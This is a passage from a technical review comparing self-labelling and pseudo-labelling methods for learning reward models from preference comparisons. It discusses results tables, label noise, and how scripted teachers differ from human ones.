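The VOTP researchers re-tested SURF with only ten labelled pairs. The table shows the scores on each dataset, averaged over five runs. "Replay" data contain everything a partially trained agent experienced while learning, and "expert" data are split equally between the behaviour of an expert and that of a partially trained agent.

| Dataset | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP |
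|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| Hopping, expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 |
| Walking, replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| Walking, expert | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 |
| Door Open | 36.8% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Drawer Open | 36.0% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Plate Slide | 15.2% | 23.2% | 57.6% |
| Sweep Into | 36.0% | 40.8% | 57.6% |

SURF improved the result on five datasets, made almost no difference on one and made it much worse on both hopping datasets. The Meta-World gains are less impressive than they look, because SURF's average was still slightly below that of an agent given zero reward for every step. The pseudo-labels had, in effect, recovered most of the performance lost to a badly trained reward model.

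This was a fair test in one respect, since the researchers searched for good settings for SURF within the recommended ranges. But it differed from the original experiment in two ways. The agents learned from fixed data, so the baseline was a reward model trained on the human labels alone rather than PEBBLE. The budget was also only ten answers, far below any that Park and colleagues tried, and their Meta-World budgets ran from 400 to 10,000.

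The same comparison covers Flow-to-Better, which generates improved trajectories and adds them to the training data as preferred examples. With ten labels, it averaged 85.4 on D4RL and 48.6% on Meta-World. Each run took about two days, versus less than two hours for VOTP, so the researchers used its default settings, although they had tuned SURF.

Hu and colleagues ran SURF in the original setting, where the agent keeps collecting new behaviour. They used the public code and settings of MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimates of future reward fit the labelled comparisons. Adding the automatic comparisons improved SURF, PEBBLE and MRN. SURF's pseudo-labels had therefore not already supplied the information in the success test, as expected, since they only restate the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues say that SURF takes its labels from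 a learned estimate of future reward, but it takes them from the reward model. This mistake probably didn't affect the results, because they ran existing code.

In the STRAPPER experiments, plain pseudo-labelling with a threshold beat PEBBLE on Walker and Quadruped. This is the closest thing to a replication of SURF's gain over PEBBLE, but the curves average only three runs. None of these later experiments tested the sixfold saving on Window Open, so that figure still comes only from a comparison between two papers.

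### What the unlabelled data contain

The table also shows larger gains from VOTP where the stored behaviour was worse. It added 54.6 and 33.9 points on the two replay datasets but only 16.6 and 4.7 on the two expert ones. The labels matter less when the data are good, since offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour. However, the comparison mixes label sources, because people labelled the hopping replay dataset and a script labelled the rest. SURF didn't follow this pattern. It helped on one replay dataset and hurt on the other.

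The size of the unlabelled pool matters too. In the VOTP experiments, performance generally improved as the threshold for accepting a pseudo-label rose, but it declined at high values on the hopping replay dataset. Because rendering video is slow, the experiments used a fixed pool of pairs, so a stricter threshold left fewer labels to train on. SURF can draw more pairs from its replay buffer with almost no extra work, so a strict threshold limits it less.

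Xu and colleagues ran the most controlled study of unlabelled data. They used PersonalLLM, in which simulated users compare responses written by language models. The labelled comparisons always used responses from six of those models, while the unlabelled pool also included varying shares of responses from two others. Accuracy with clean labels was around 95%, so the team flipped 20% of the labels to leave room for improvement. A version of PerSPL trained only on the labelled comparisons scored 81.5%. The table shows how much self-labelling added, averaged over ten runs.

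| Share of the pool from unfamiliar models | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 2.6 to 3.8 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

A pool with a quarter unfamiliar responses worked nearly as well as a fully familiar one, but an entirely unfamiliar pool gave only about a fifth of the gain. The gain never became a loss, which is encouraging, but the shift was fairly mild. A different language model wrote the responses, but the prompts came from the same benchmark, and a large frozen reward model converted every response into numbers before PerSPL received it.

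This problem is harder for a robot's reward model, because the agent's behaviour keeps moving away from the segments the teacher judged, and there is no large frozen model to help identify what old and new behaviour have in common. New answers from the teacher reduce the shift, but only until the query budget runs out.

### Wrong labels, and when to overrule a teacher

Hu and colleagues flipped 0%, 10% or 20% of a scripted teacher's answers and compared MRN with STL-MRN, the same method with automatic comparisons added. Both did worse as the error rate rose, but STL-MRN stayed ahead. According to the formula in their paper, even the 0% teacher could make mistakes on close pairs, because it sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

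The slope formula suggests why the extra comparisons helped. For a pair to which the model assigns a probability of 0.5, a correct label has a slope of size 0.5. If one in five of the teacher's labels is wrong, the wrong labels partly cancel the correct ones, and the average slope falls to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The automatic comparisons don't depend on the teacher, so the teacher's mistakes don't reduce their slope. But automatic labels can also be wrong. If a robot drifts about before opening the door in one attempt and holds the handle without pulling in another, the program will label the drifting as better.

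*RIME* (2024) deals with wrong labels without an outside score. It keeps PEBBLE's loop and adds a warm start for the reward model between the novelty phase and the first comparisons. It then treats every answer as possibly wrong. It keeps answers that fit the reward model's predictions, reverses the most implausible ones, and drops the other implausible ones from the training set. The reward model can therefore change an answer that somebody gave, unlike in SURF, where it labels pairs that nobody has judged.

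RIME's algorithm starts with a policy, a reward model and a network that estimates future reward. It has no network for producing artificial examples, although Hu and colleagues describe it as correcting labels with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces such examples and another tries to detect them. They ran RIME's released code with its published settings, so they presumably tested the real method. STL-MRN outperformed RIME on all six Meta-World tasks, but STL-MRN also had a success test that RIME lacked.

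Probability theory shows when a program should overrule a teacher. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the teacher's answer is wrong, and let $q$ be the probability that A is really better, judged without that answer. If the teacher chooses B, the probability that A is nevertheless better is

$$\frac{q\,\varepsilon}{q\,\varepsilon + (1-q)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When the teacher prefers B, the probability that A is actually better exceeds one half only if the model's confidence in A, $q$, is greater than the teacher's accuracy, $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose $q = 0.99$. If the teacher errs one time in ten, A is better with probability 0.92 and reversing the label makes sense. If the teacher errs one time in a hundred, the probability is exactly 0.5, so reversing the label is as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

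The formula assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, but it often isn't. If the true $q$ were 0.87, about the accuracy of LEASE's pseudo-labels on its robot-hand tasks, and the teacher erred one time in ten, a reversal would be wrong more often than right.

Reversing labels that the model considers unlikely also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are random. But a person's most surprising answers can be the most informative. STRAPPER gives the example of two nearly identical drives, only one of which hits a pedestrian. A half-trained model that can't tell the drives apart may assign the person's answer a low probability, and reversing that answer would train the model on the opposite of what the person meant. When several people supply the labels, a minority preference can also look like an error. Asking the person again takes about four seconds and would usually distinguish a slip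 from a real preference.

Self-labelling can sometimes produce a model more accurate than its training labels when the errors in those labels are random. In the PersonalLLM study, a model trained on labels that were 80% correct got 81.5% of the test pairs right, which means it had averaged out some of the noise. Its most confident predictions were probably even better, so its pseudo-labels may have been more accurate than the labels it learned from. That would explain why unlabelled responses helped more in this study than in the tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit.

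Random errors also interfere with confidence thresholds. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a reward model that matched how often people chose each option would give the better option a probability of only about 0.8, even in an obvious pair. Few pairs should then pass a threshold of 0.99, and many of those that do may pass because the model has memorised its training labels. A threshold chosen with a perfect scripted teacher may therefore work quite differently with a person.

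On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. PerSPL scored higher than MRM at every level, by 5.1 points at 40% and 6.7 points at 50%. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about what anyone prefers, so PerSPL's lead at 50% can't come from learning those preferences better. It must come from another difference between the methods or from chance, and the same cause may explain part of the lead at 40%.

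### People and scripted teachers

The table below lists the main results. The last column gives the result without the added comparisons and then with them, unless noted otherwise. The baselines, tasks and measures differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Method and test | Outside information | Budget | Labeller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, one manipulation task | None | A few hundred | Script | About 50% → about 100% success |
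| SURF re-test, D4RL | None | 10 | Script; people on one dataset | 65.3 → 60.7 |
| SURF re-test, Meta-World | None | 10 | Script | 31.0% → 49.0% success |
| LEASE, locomotion, two algorithms | None | 100 | People | 59.4 → 64.4; 65.2 → 66.4 |
| SSRM, Llama 3 | None | About 44,000 | Public datasets | 68.8% → 84.2% accuracy |
| PerSPL, Reddit summaries | None beyond the baseline's frozen features | 100 per user | People | 69.5% → 70.7% accuracy |
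| SeqRank (root form), Cheetah | Assumes consistent preferences | 200 | Five people | 47.7% more reward |
| LiRE, button task | Assumes consistent preferences | 200 | One of its authors | 43.3% → 90.7% success |
| VOTP, D4RL | Video network | 10 | Script; people on one dataset | 65.3 → 92.8 |
| VOTP, Meta-World | Video network | 10 | Script | 31.0% → 67.6% success |
| VOTP, lifting a real banana | Video network | 5 | One person | 5 of 10 → 8 of 10 |
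| RL-SaLLM-F, imagined segments | Language model | No human labels | Language model | 66.9% → 74.5% of pairs ranked correctly |
| STL-PbRL, Door Open | Fitness function | 100 or 400 | Script | Near-total failure → some success |

The large gains with human labels come from very small trials, with one judge, five participants or ten attempts by a robot. Self-labelling on larger sets of human comparisons produced smaller gains, about one point for PerSPL and between one and five for LEASE. Hu and colleagues tested STL-PbRL only with scripted teachers, and SURF's only result with human labels among these tests was a large loss on the hopping replay dataset. The experiments therefore don't show that the advantages of STL-PbRL or SURF carry over to human teachers.

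Human labels aren't always harder to learn from than scripted ones. VOTP used human labels for the hopping replay dataset because, it reports, no baseline learned well from scripted labels there, even from large numbers of them. But its own reference run, which had scripted labels for the extra pairs, scored 91.3 on that dataset.

A scripted teacher is an especially favorable test condition for STL-PbRL. On Meta-World, the teacher prefers the segment with the higher true reward, which the benchmark's designers wrote to lead the robot to success. Hu and colleagues use a fitness function that measures success, or something close to it, both for the extra comparisons and to grade the finished agent. The teacher, the extra comparisons and the final grade therefore largely favor the same behavior. The extra comparisons rarely conflict with the teacher's preferences, and if they did, the final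 grade would be unlikely to show it.

A person might want the door opened gently, but the fitness function counts an attempt that slams it open as a success and a careful attempt that stops slightly short as a failure. The program then labels the slam as better, whatever the person said about similar clips. In the last phase of training, STL-PbRL no longer asks the teacher for answers, so no new human labels correct this. The success rate could rise while the learned reward moves further from what the person wanted.

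A test on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, shows the overlap in detail. Hu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with 1,000 comparisons, and the robot had to hold its body 0.2 metres above the ground. The scripted teacher penalised the squared distance from that height and any tilt, while the fitness function averaged the height error at the four corners of the body. When the body is level, that average equals the distance from 0.2 metres, so the two measures rank any two moments identically. In that case, the extra comparisons amount to more answers from the same teacher, and a fair baseline would have had a larger comparison budget.

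In a second task, the robot had to hold its body at a 30-degree slope. The fitness function contained that target, but the teacher's orientation term, as the paper states it, penalises any tilt. If the teacher kept that term, its answers taught the baseline to stay level, and only STL-PbRL received information about the target slope.
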